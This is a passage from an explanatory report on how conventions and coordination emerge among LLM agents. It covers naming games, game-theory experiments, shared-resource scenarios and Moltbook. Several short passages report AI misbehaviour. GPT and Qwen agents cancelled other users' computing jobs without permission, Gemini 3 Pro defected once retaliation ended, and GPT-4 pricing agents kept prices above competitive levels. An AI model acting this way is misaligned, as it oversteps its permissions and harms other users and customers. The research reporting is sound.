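The winner is more predictable in larger groups because a small group can drift towards the less favoured word by luck. Suppose each agent independently chooses M with probability 0.56, as Llama 3.1 did on its third move. In a group of 24, Q would be ahead about one time in five. In a group of 1,000, Q would be ahead less than once in 10,000 tries, and the agents would go on to reinforce M's usual lead.

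Flint and colleagues describe a group so large that luck plays no part with the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose memory changes from k to something else, and the sum counts those whose memory becomes k. When all agents remember only the same word, nothing changes, so full agreement on either word solves the equation. But agreement may be unstable, so that a few stray choices are enough to start the group moving away from it. For most combinations of model and words, either agreement on the favoured word was the only stable outcome, or agreement on either word was stable but the group's starting point led to the favoured one.

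The group size at which the winning word became certain ranged from two agents, when Llama 3.1 chose between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, when QwQ-32B chose between "Black" and "White". Large Llama 3.1 groups never agreed on a word for two of the pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable.

Anagnou and Salge argue that a large group's choice no longer counts as a norm, because the group would reach the same result every time, whereas norms vary between communities that start in similar conditions. This is stricter than the usual definition of a convention, which requires only that another choice would have worked as well. A large group's choice often meets that definition, since the other word would have worked as well if the group had started with it. But someone who knew the model and the options could predict a large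 group's choice, which nobody could have done for Twitter's users in 2007.

### Groups in which agents meet only some of the others

Passaro and colleagues used the same recorded probabilities to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, in which each agent met only its own contacts. Leaving aside the two pairs of words on which Llama 3.1 had trouble agreeing, every combination of model and word pair reached agreement on every type of network. Agreement could take 12 times as long when each agent had only four contacts as when any agent could meet any other. The same word usually won on every type of network, but GPT-4o groups nearly always chose "she" over "he" when all agents could meet, and usually chose "he" when each had four contacts.

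Agents with ten options had more trouble agreeing when their network was sparse. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert connected each of 16 Gemini agents to three others and let them choose among ten letters. On networks with tight clusters or central agents, the agents often stopped changing while several letters were still in use. A longer memory made agents on those networks settle sooner, but on separate local conventions.

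Position mattered even more for committed minorities. Passaro and colleagues tested a network in which a few agents had far more contacts than the rest. The median critical mass was 35% when the committed agents had the fewest contacts, 16% when their positions were random, and 3% when they had the most contacts. The early adopters of retweet markers on Twitter were also unusually well connected, though none of them was indispensable.

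### Groups that mix developers

In these experiments, all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Ashery and colleagues suggest groups that mix models as a subject for future research, but neither Flint and colleagues nor Passaro and colleagues tested them. This is the largest gap in the evidence about separately deployed agents, which will often come from different developers.

When choosing between "her" and "his", QwQ-32B groups and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his". Single agents of the four models had shown almost identical preferences. These results suggest that problems could arise in a group containing both QwQ-32B and GPT-4o agents, because each model's responses would tend to push the group toward a different word.

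A mixed group might still agree, since agents running any of these models adjust to what their partners do. The winning name would presumably depend on how many agents ran each model and how strongly each model favoured its name. Agents that merely lean towards a name are easier to win over than committed ones, so a model run by a minority of agents would probably need more of them for its name to win than the critical-mass figures suggest. The group could also remain divided, especially if agents mostly met others running the same model. Researchers could easily test this in simulation by giving half the agents one model's recorded probabilities and half another's.

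### How close this comes to the hashtag

The naming game resembles the spread of the hashtag in that no authority chooses the name and participants learn it from earlier use. Someone who copied #sandiegofire from another person's post was following precedent, as an agent does when it adopts the letter its last partner used.

But the agents have much less information than Twitter's users did. Each sees only its own last few meetings, has no public feed, and cannot tell how popular a name is across the whole group. The groups still agree, which suggests that agents with a feed would agree faster. However, a feed would also show every agent the same accidental early choice, so a poor one could spread just as fast.

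The letters have no use outside the game either. A letter such as Q earns points only when a partner chooses it too, whereas a hashtag that helped people find posts about a fire could be worth typing before anyone else had adopted it. The experimenters also supplied the list of letters, so the agents, unlike Messina, didn't have to invent a name or persuade others to try it.

Two simulations come closer to the original, because their agents wrote messages freely and began using hashtags without being told to. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), one agent wrote "#cooperation" and two other tags in its first message. Another agent in the same cluster copied them, and a third picked them up when it joined later. Hashtags also spread through messages in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*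 (2025), where agents decided whether to visit a crowded bar. In both cases the particular tags spread by precedent, but the models had already learned the convention of using # from human writing.

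## Games in which interests conflict or agents must choose differently

In the naming game, every agent gains equally from any shared name, so the agents only need to learn which one the others will use. Coordination is harder when two agents prefer different matches, when an agent does very badly if it alone tries for the best match, or when agents need to avoid making the same choice.

Agents may fail at such problems because different options stand out to them, or because they gain by behaving badly. If they would succeed once each could reliably learn what the others were about to do, they had only failed to predict each other. This knowledge wouldn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does,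 so in a single round no focal point can make cooperation the better choice.

### Battle of the Sexes

Suppose the two Leeds firms have already printed different tags on their leaflets. Both still want to use the same tag, but firm A prefers #LeedsFlood and firm B prefers #LeedsFloods. Game theorists call this Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities.

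| | B uses #LeedsFlood | B uses #LeedsFloods |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses #LeedsFlood** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses #LeedsFloods** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Matching on either firm's favourite is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each firm chooses at random, using its own favourite with probability 10/17. The firms then match 2 × 10/17 × 7/17 = 48% of the time and earn about 4.1 points each, less than either would get from matching on the other's favourite. Much smaller payoff differences spoiled coordination among Crawford and colleagues' human players. If the firms meet repeatedly, they can take turns and average 8.5 points each, but they still have to settle whose favourite to use first.

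In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play both this game, with these payoffs, and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts were in English, Arabic or Vietnamese and described each agent as cooperative or selfish. In some experiments, each agent could send one message before every choice.

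Messages did not reliably help in Battle of the Sexes. Over ten rounds without messages, pairs of GPT-4o agents went from almost always choosing differently to agreeing moderately often. With messages, they improved less and did worse overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. This may be because an agent can gain by announcing its own favourite if the other gives way.

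The effect of messages depended on the language. In Vietnamese, Llama 4 Maverick agents did as well or better in Battle of the Sexes when they could send messages, but in English and Arabic they often did slightly worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages made them more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. The payoffs were the same in all three languages, so the wording must have changed how the model interpreted the game. The evidence for any single comparison is weak, because the researchers ran each configuration only ten times and the results for Battle of the Sexes varied widely. Both agents in each pair also used the same language, so the results don't show how an agent with English instructions would do with a partner instructed in Vietnamese.

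### Stag Hunt

In a Stag Hunt, everyone agrees on the best outcome, but trying for it is risky. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) used a four-player version in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. If all four hunt a stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3.

All four hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is all four hunting hares. A hare is worth 3 points for certain, so the stag is the better choice only if the probability that the other three all join in is above 0.3. If each of them independently hunts the stag with probability q, this requires q³ > 0.3, or q above about 0.67. With only one partner, q would only need to be above 0.3. So even if the stag is the obvious target to everyone, a player with modest doubts about each of the others should hunt a hare.

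Madmoun and Lahlou tested mixed groups of four models from different developers (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) and "same-family" groups, which contained two models from each of two families. In some games, each player broadcast a single word before choosing but was free to act differently. The table shows how often players cooperated by hunting the stag.

| Group | No messages | One word each |
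|---|---|---|
| **Four different models** | 0% | 96.7% |
| **Two same-family pairs** | 52.2% | 100% |

A single word can work this well because nobody gains by misleading the others. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the other players do, so a player has no selfish reason to announce a stag hunt and then hunt hare. The players in the mixed groups had therefore failed to predict each other, even though the payoffs heavily penalized wrong predictions.

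It is less clear why the same-family groups did better without messages. The prompts did not identify the models behind the other players, so agents could not have recognised related models and trusted them for that reason. Related models may have had the same habits, or the pairs may have come from families that are more willing to hunt the stag with anyone. Testing groups of four copies of each model would help to separate these explanations. Madmoun and Lahlou report that GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from OpenAI, also always cooperated with messages and never without them, so having the same developer is apparently not enough.

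The same researchers found that messages could reduce earnings in a game about contributing to a common pot. Each of four players received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, and players could then pay to fine one another. A contributor got back only 0.4 of each token, so players earned more by keeping their tokens. Messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the game multiplied the pot by 4, contributors got each token back in full. Messages then raised the contribution rate from 55% to 100%, and earnings also rose. Contributions in the first version were low largely because of the incentives, which messages did not change.

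### A survey of 38 games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as always choosing the same option. Nine leading models played only the fixed strategies. Most games lasted ten rounds, and players could see the history, so they could respond to earlier choices.

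The models' coordination rates, the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. These rates are hard to interpret as a measure of agreement because they pool six games with different aims: two versions of Battle of the Sexes, two versions of the Stag Hunt, a focal-point game, and matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so good players match only half the time. If the games count equally, a model that matched in 92% of rounds in the other five would score only about 0.85 overall. In the Stag Hunt, two players who both settle for hares also count as coordinated. Affonso gives no separate result for the focal-point game, which is the one closest to the choice between the Leeds tags.

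Models differed far more in how often they cooperated in ten games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, Opus played only against fixed strategies, while Nano also played against other models, some of which rarely cooperated.

Comparisons between model versions are more reliable when both took the same tests. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The newer models responded differently to the same payoffs.

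This drift matters for any agent deciding whether to hunt a stag, because the decision depends on what it expects its partner to do. Months of good experience with another firm's agent may be a poor guide once that firm updates its model. Experience within a single game can also mislead. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds.

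### Why identical agents crowd the same road

In Lewis's example of the telephone call that goes dead, the two people reconnect only if one calls back and the other waits. The rule "the original caller rings back" works because it refers to a difference between them. Two identical agents in identical situations could not use such a rule because nothing would distinguish them.

The shared habits that help copies agree on a tag make it harder for them to choose differently. Two agents with the same probabilities match with probability Σ p_i², which is never less than 1/m when there are m options. With two options, copies therefore match at least half the time, while two models that always choose opposite options never match.

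Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied this with two identical roads. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. When a share p of the commuters take road A, the average trip is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

An even split between the two roads gives a travel time of 60 minutes. If 50 copies of a model read the same text and always give their most probable answer, they all take the same road and spend 100 minutes on it, which is the worst possible result. If each copy tosses a coin instead, the average is 60.8 minutes.

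The researchers ran this game for 60 rounds with 50 agents based on GPT-5.4 mini. Each agent saw its own last five trips and, in most versions, a message broadcast to everyone.

| Daily broadcast | Typical average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

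Without a broadcast, nearly every agent changed roads each day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on one road, apparently because they all wrongly expected the others to leave it. When 47 agents are on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, but an agent that switched alone would need only 26.4. Switching would have helped both that agent and the group, so a conflict of interests can't explain the jam.

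Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted less severely to the warning. Both became more likely to avoid the recommended road, but neither stuck to the other one. More reasoning did not reliably help. It cut GPT-5.4 mini's average trip under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded one road even without the warning. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups of models, which might spread out more easily.

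Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they got reports of travel times or the tip and warning. Some people regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it, and these habits roughly offset each other. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents were avoiding. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80.

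### Giving agents something to differ by

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the same team, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, ran a second experiment to test what would help agents spread out. Nine agents each had one job left and one chance to send it to a server. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so a good split would complete eight. The agents couldn't communicate, and they all saw the same evidence that A had just recovered from a failure.

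Four of the five models sent almost every job to A, so A completed six jobs and B sat idle. An agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed, compared with a six-in-nine chance at A. Telling two of the models that nine agents were waiting did not solve the problem. If every agent independently picks A with the same probability, the group completes at most 7.40 jobs on average, which it reaches at a probability of about 0.74.

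The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. All nine agents had the same number in some groups and different numbers in others. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
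| **GPT-6 Luna** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns come from the same prompts, arranged into different groups. Sol and Gemini chose A about equally often in both groupings, so their gains came from group members no longer all making the same choice.

Haiku needed an explicit rule. When the prompt told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They completed fewer than eight because how many agents had a number below 0.22 varied by chance.

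Agents from separate firms could use differences between the firms, such as their names. A rule like "the first two firms in alphabetical order use server B" would fill both servers every time. But other rules would work just as well, so the agents would first need a convention for turning names into roles.

### Reaching a total together

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and LLMs in a game called Group Binary Search, in which all players want the same result. Each player submits a number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much. Players never see each other's numbers, and play stops after 15 rounds.

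Suppose three players are together 25 short of their target. If each adds 25, they overshoot by 50. If each then subtracts 50, they end up 100 short. To reach the target, either each player must make about a third of the correction, or one must make all of it while the others change nothing.

The table shows the average number of rounds that groups needed when they knew the size of the error. The human results come from an earlier experiment with the same targets and group sizes. The models reasoned in writing before answering.

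| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 4.34 | 8.72 | 11.05 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus** | 5.02 | 8.40 | 12.00 |
| **Llama 3.3** | 10.34 | 14.64 | 14.75 |
| **Groups mixing several models** | 13.82 | 15.00 | 15.00 |

DeepSeek came close to the human results, and small groups of every model tested this way beat people when players learned only the direction of the error. But people made much better use of the error's size. On average, they corrected about 77% of the error each time, while the models corrected about 139% and so overshot.

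Some people also took on a role without discussion. In the largest groups, 19% of people kept the same number throughout a game and let others adjust. No model agent did this. People also got faster over successive games, while the models mostly did not.

Incentives can't have caused these failures, since nobody gains from a wrong total. Mixing models gave the players different habits, but the mixed groups did worst. Unlike on the two roads, players here have to differ in a way that determines how much each of them adjusts. The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones may be steadier.

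### Separate agents sharing a resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) introduces 77 more realistic scenarios in which several users' requests compete for a limited resource. It compares a single agent that serves every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

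| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| **Queue for adding code to a project** | Value of code added before a deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| **Clinic calendar** | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

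In a fourth setting, agents shared a food order or a travel booking, and one user made a special request. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

Conflicting loyalties could explain some of the agents' behaviour. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, and Opus 5 never interfered this way yet still did much worse as a team. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four members to sixteen.

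The coordinator could also see every user's request, so the comparison mixes the effects of loyalty and information. The remedies that Paliskara and colleagues tried are better evidence of the causes, because each agent still served its own user. In the code queue, teams had rarely put the most valuable changes first. When every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent dropped the last change from the list, the teams achieved 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead, so they had lacked a common ranking, much as the Leeds agents lack a common tag.

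The failures with food orders and bookings had more to do with timing. In at least 94% of completed runs, the agent that placed the order was due to receive the special request, but in at most 67% did it have the request in view at checkout. When a check blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the check.

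Direct messages did not always help. In the computing scenarios, Opus 5 teams scored only 7% without them. In the clinic, however, teams did at least as well without them for four of the five models, and Opus 5's success rate was 81.0% without them and 69.5% with them. The clinic's agents could all read the same calendar and patient notes, so they had a shared record to work from even when they couldn't message each other.

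## What deployed agents have been seen to do

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, is the nearest parallel so far to early Twitter. Its agents belong to many different owners, post in public, and can read what other agents write. They can start communities, called submolts, and post, comment and vote there, while people mostly watch.

Agents typically join Moltbook through OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installs a file from Moltbook called skill.md, which tells the agent to download another file, heartbeat.md, every 30 minutes and work through its checklist. The checklist covers tasks such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting. Twitter's users also had a public feed, but they weren't sent regular instructions like these. When thousands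 of Moltbook agents share a habit, they may have picked it up from the site's instructions.

### Moltbook's growth and sale

Moltbook launched on 28 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Agents wrote about 7,400 posts on 30 January. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, reports that activity peaked in the second week and then declined, and that many accounts were active only briefly and never returned. By 9 March, 92.7% of the agents that had acted at least five times had been silent for more than two days.

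On 10 March Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook. The two founders were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026). *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands* (Curry, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the site would stay open. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that the site was still online in July, with old posts unchanged.

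The October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), counts more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. An archive that ended on 6 May already contained about 179,000 agents. The two counts may use different methods, but they suggest that few new agents joined after the spring.

### What the studies measured

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have formed conventions, partly because they measured different things. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counted repeated messages in the first three and a half days. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents write differently after contact with others. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for kinds of post typical of each community. *Attraction, Not Adaptation*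 (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed communities' language for 18 weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after changes to the site's instructions.

| Study | Agents in the data | Data end | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 6,159 | 31 January | 34.1% of messages are exact duplicates |
| Li, Li and Zhou | About 39,700 | 8 February | Votes and commenting don't change what agents write later |
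| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 | 28 February | 130 of 189 communities have a recognisable kind of post |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 120,811 | 9 March | Activity follows the site's instructions, and agents don't enforce norms |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 179,062 | 6 May | Communities grow apart because of who joins and who stays |

### Whether communities have norms

Feng and colleagues used a program to group posts by meaning within each of the 189 communities that had at least 100 posts. They then used a language model to judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear pattern. The model found a clear pattern in 406 of the 861 groups, spread across 130 communities. The researchers conclude that agents converge on norms specific to their community.

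This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The ten posts nearest the centre of a group are bound to resemble one another, and posts on one subject may follow a pattern even if their authors have never read each other's posts. The study also didn't measure whether the patterns grew stronger over time, as they should if agents were converging. Feng and colleagues checked the model's judgements against a simple text search for one format, and the two agreed almost perfectly. But that format is a line of computer code, which is much easier to recognise than a norm of style or manners.

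Feng and colleagues also draw their evidence that agents enforce norms from this format, called mbc-20. Agents used it to create digital tokens by posting short commands, and these posts spread into 47 of the 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. The researchers found 886 posts in such communities that discussed the format in ordinary language, and 305 of them were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

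Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that agents enforce norms. Posts in their data received 3.16 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, and 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes in total. The two findings are compatible, since agents can complain in words without downvoting. But a complaint enforces a norm only if it affects the offender, and Feng and colleagues didn't test whether the accounts posting tokens cut back after others objected.

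### Whether agents influence one another

A convention can spread by precedent only if agents change what they do after seeing what others have done. Li, Li and Zhou tested for this in two ways, again using a program that measures how much texts differ in meaning.

They first looked at votes. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and picked out the posts with the highest and lowest scores in each batch. If agents learn from votes, the next batch should be closer to the popular posts and further from the unpopular ones. The researchers measured this with

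NP = [d(next, low) − d(current, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(current, high)],

where d is the distance between the average meanings of two sets of posts. A positive value means that the agent has moved towards what other agents liked. The values clustered around zero, and they looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

The other test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's later posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to random posts from the same day.

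These are careful tests of whether agents change their subject or general style, but they could easily miss a small convention, such as a switch from #LeedsFloods to #LeedsFlood. Li, Li and Zhou also compared short sequences of words and again found no effect, but one new tag would barely change that measure either.

Feng and colleagues report that votes do influence agents. After their most popular post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less like their profile descriptions than their earlier posts had been. But agents generally drifted away from their descriptions during their first week, so the popular post may not have been the cause. This study has no comparison like the shuffled votes in the other one.

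Li, Li and Zhou also asked deployed agents a question similar to one of Schelling's. They posted requests on Moltbook for the names of influential users or representative posts. The agents did not converge on an answer, and some of the users or posts they named did not exist. Nobody had asked the agents to match one another's answers, so the replies show only that no user or post was an obvious answer to all of them.

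### Communities that grow apart

Li, Han and colleagues studied 42 of the more active communities. On average, posts within a community became slightly more alike over the 18 weeks, while posts across the whole site became more varied. After correction for the number of tests, similarity rose significantly in 12 communities and fell significantly in eight. Vocabularies also diverged in 816 of the 861 pairs of communities. Falling activity could account for some of this divergence, because small samples of words tend to look more different.

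To test whether individual agents had changed, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks. None of the communities that had become more uniform showed a significant rise in uniformity among these long-term members. Newcomers, however, already resembled the community they chose when they first posted, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for another community picked at random. Agents whose posts were typical of their community also stayed slightly longer, 3.69 weeks against 3.40.

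Li, Han and colleagues infer that communities develop their own language by attracting and keeping compatible agents, without anyone adapting. Part of the similarity must come from the subject, since a first post in a cybersecurity community will probably be about cybersecurity. Also, a person may need months to pick up a group's way of talking, but a language model can imitate text as soon as it is in the prompt. An agent that read the community's posts just before writing its own would seem compatible on arrival, even though it had copied everything. The test on long-term members rules out slow adaptation but can't detect this immediate kind.

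### A phrase, a format and a default

Three shared habits on Moltbook look most like conventions that nobody ordered agents to adopt.

Agents commonly call their owners "my human." Holtz found the phrase in about 9.4% of messages from the site's first three and a half days and describes it as an apparent cultural norm with no parallel on human social media. By 6 February it was familiar enough for agents to mock. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post in which an agent makes fun of every "my human gave me freedom" post on the site.

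The agents may have adapted the phrase "my human" from OpenClaw's standard template for notes about the owner, which has the heading "About Your Human". The phrase also has little to do with coordination. An agent that wrote "my owner" instead would be understood just as well, so it didn't need to expect others to use the same words.

The **mbc-20 format** works much more like a convention, because a command to create a token is useful only if it follows the format other participants recognise. A typical post names the format, the operation, the token and an amount. Such posts make up 57.2% of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data. On 9 February they made up 96%, so two posts drawn at random from that day would both use the format about 92% of the time, a higher match rate than Twitter's retweet markers reached.

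But the format imitates BRC-20, an existing scheme for creating tokens on Bitcoin, and its users could hope to make money. Moltbook didn't instruct agents to use the format, and later told them to keep cryptocurrency promotion out of the main community. Owners may still have told their agents to take part or used simple scripts to do it. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the format to its first user or establish how many agents adopted it on their own initiative.

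**Posting in "general".** An agent that wants readers has to guess where other agents will look, much as Schelling's students had to guess where to meet in New York. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 63.4% of posts went to "general", one of thousands of communities available. Nearly two thirds of the posts there were commands to create tokens, but the community's share was already 67.8% in the first few days, before the wave of mbc-20.

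The name is an obvious choice for a post on any subject. In all 41 saved versions of Moltbook's instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, it was also the only community that appeared in the example commands. An agent that copied the example unchanged would post there without thinking about other agents.

Holtz's repeated messages are weaker candidates for shared conventions. Seven of them appeared 9,639 times in total. The seven include cryptocurrency advertisements and an all-purpose reply beginning "this hits different". Agents hardly ever adapted these messages. Among messages that weren't exact copies, only 0.2% of sampled pairs shared more than half their combined vocabulary. Holtz counts messages, not accounts, so a few accounts could have produced much of the total.

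### Four explanations for a shared habit

If thousands of agents use the same phrase, it might have spread through the feed, or it might have come from the models' training, shared setup files or the agents' owners. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Source of the habit | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying from the feed** | Agents take up the phrase after reading it | A log of the posts each agent read before writing |
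| **Common training** | The same models use the phrase with no feed to read | The model behind each account, and runs of it in isolation |
| **Common setup files** | Use changes when the files change | Every agent's full instructions, with dates |
| **Human operators** | Use follows owners' requests or schedules | Messages from owners, and a record of who controls which accounts |

Only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude. Li, Han and colleagues note that their archive lacks the agents' full instructions. The published collections include what agents wrote but not what each one had just read, which a researcher would most need to know to detect copying.

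The best evidence on how instructions affect agents comes from six changes Moltbook made to its files. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity shortly before and after each one. On 8 February the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, and their average number of actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March Moltbook revised its checklist to instruct agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

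The researchers conclude that agents carry out explicit steps in the checklist and ignore general advice. Their figures only partly support this. A limit on actions may work because the site blocks anything beyond it, whatever the agent has read. The March checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of discussions in which the original author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also included an instruction to upvote anything the agent enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The data cover just four days after this change, so its full effects may not have appeared yet.

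Some of the agents' habits persisted through all six changes, including their flattering tone and their similar descriptions of themselves. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the models. That is reasonable, but parts of the files also never changed, and those parts could explain the habits' persistence just as well.

Human involvement is especially hard to measure. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that one dramatic post came from a person who had exploited a security flaw to write under an agent's name. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Ning Li that used the timing of posts to separate human influence from automatic activity and found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes.

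Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that large groups of accounts did not share an owner, because all but eight of the 106,916 linked accounts on X (formerly Twitter) controlled a single agent. But 71% of those X accounts had no profile text and only the default picture, and one person can open many such accounts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that the same person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents. Some accounts may also send messages without using a language model for each one. The most active account Zerhoudi and colleagues studied typically waited 0.012 seconds between actions, which suggests a script sending prepared text.

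An experiment could separate the explanations better than collecting more posts would. A site might show half its new agents a feed in which "your assistant's owner" replaces "my human", and give half of each group setup files without the word "human". If the phrase depended on the feed, agents shown the altered feed would use it less, whichever setup files they had. If agents that had seen it in neither place still used it, it probably came from training. Random assignment would also spread the owners' influence evenly across the groups.

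### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Moltbook's agents had little to gain from most of their shared habits. Sellers have much more to gain from a shared habit of charging high prices, at their customers' expense.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns €500 a day if both charge a high price and €200 if both charge a low one. A station that cuts its price alone earns €800 a day until the other responds. If the other follows a day later and prices then stay low for ten days, the first gains €300 and then loses €3,000. If the other's software follows within minutes, the first gains almost nothing from the cut. Fast, visible responses can therefore keep prices high without any message between the sellers, even though each would earn more by undercutting the other if they competed only once.

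Germany's petrol stations must report price changes to a public database as they happen. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used these records to study pricing software that became widely available there in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Stations that appeared to adopt the software increased their profit margins only if they had local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

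Better forecasting of demand doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should have helped the isolated stations too. But the study can't show what the software was doing. Two programs may have learned to respond to each other's prices, or both stations may have bought similar software that tended to set high prices from the start. Researchers face the same problem on Moltbook when they try to distinguish copying from a common origin.

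Experiments with language models can rule out more of the alternative explanations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and was told to seek long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest cooperating, and the agents couldn't send each other messages. Prices settled above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how far above. A firm could therefore unintentionally end up with a pricing agent that avoids competition.

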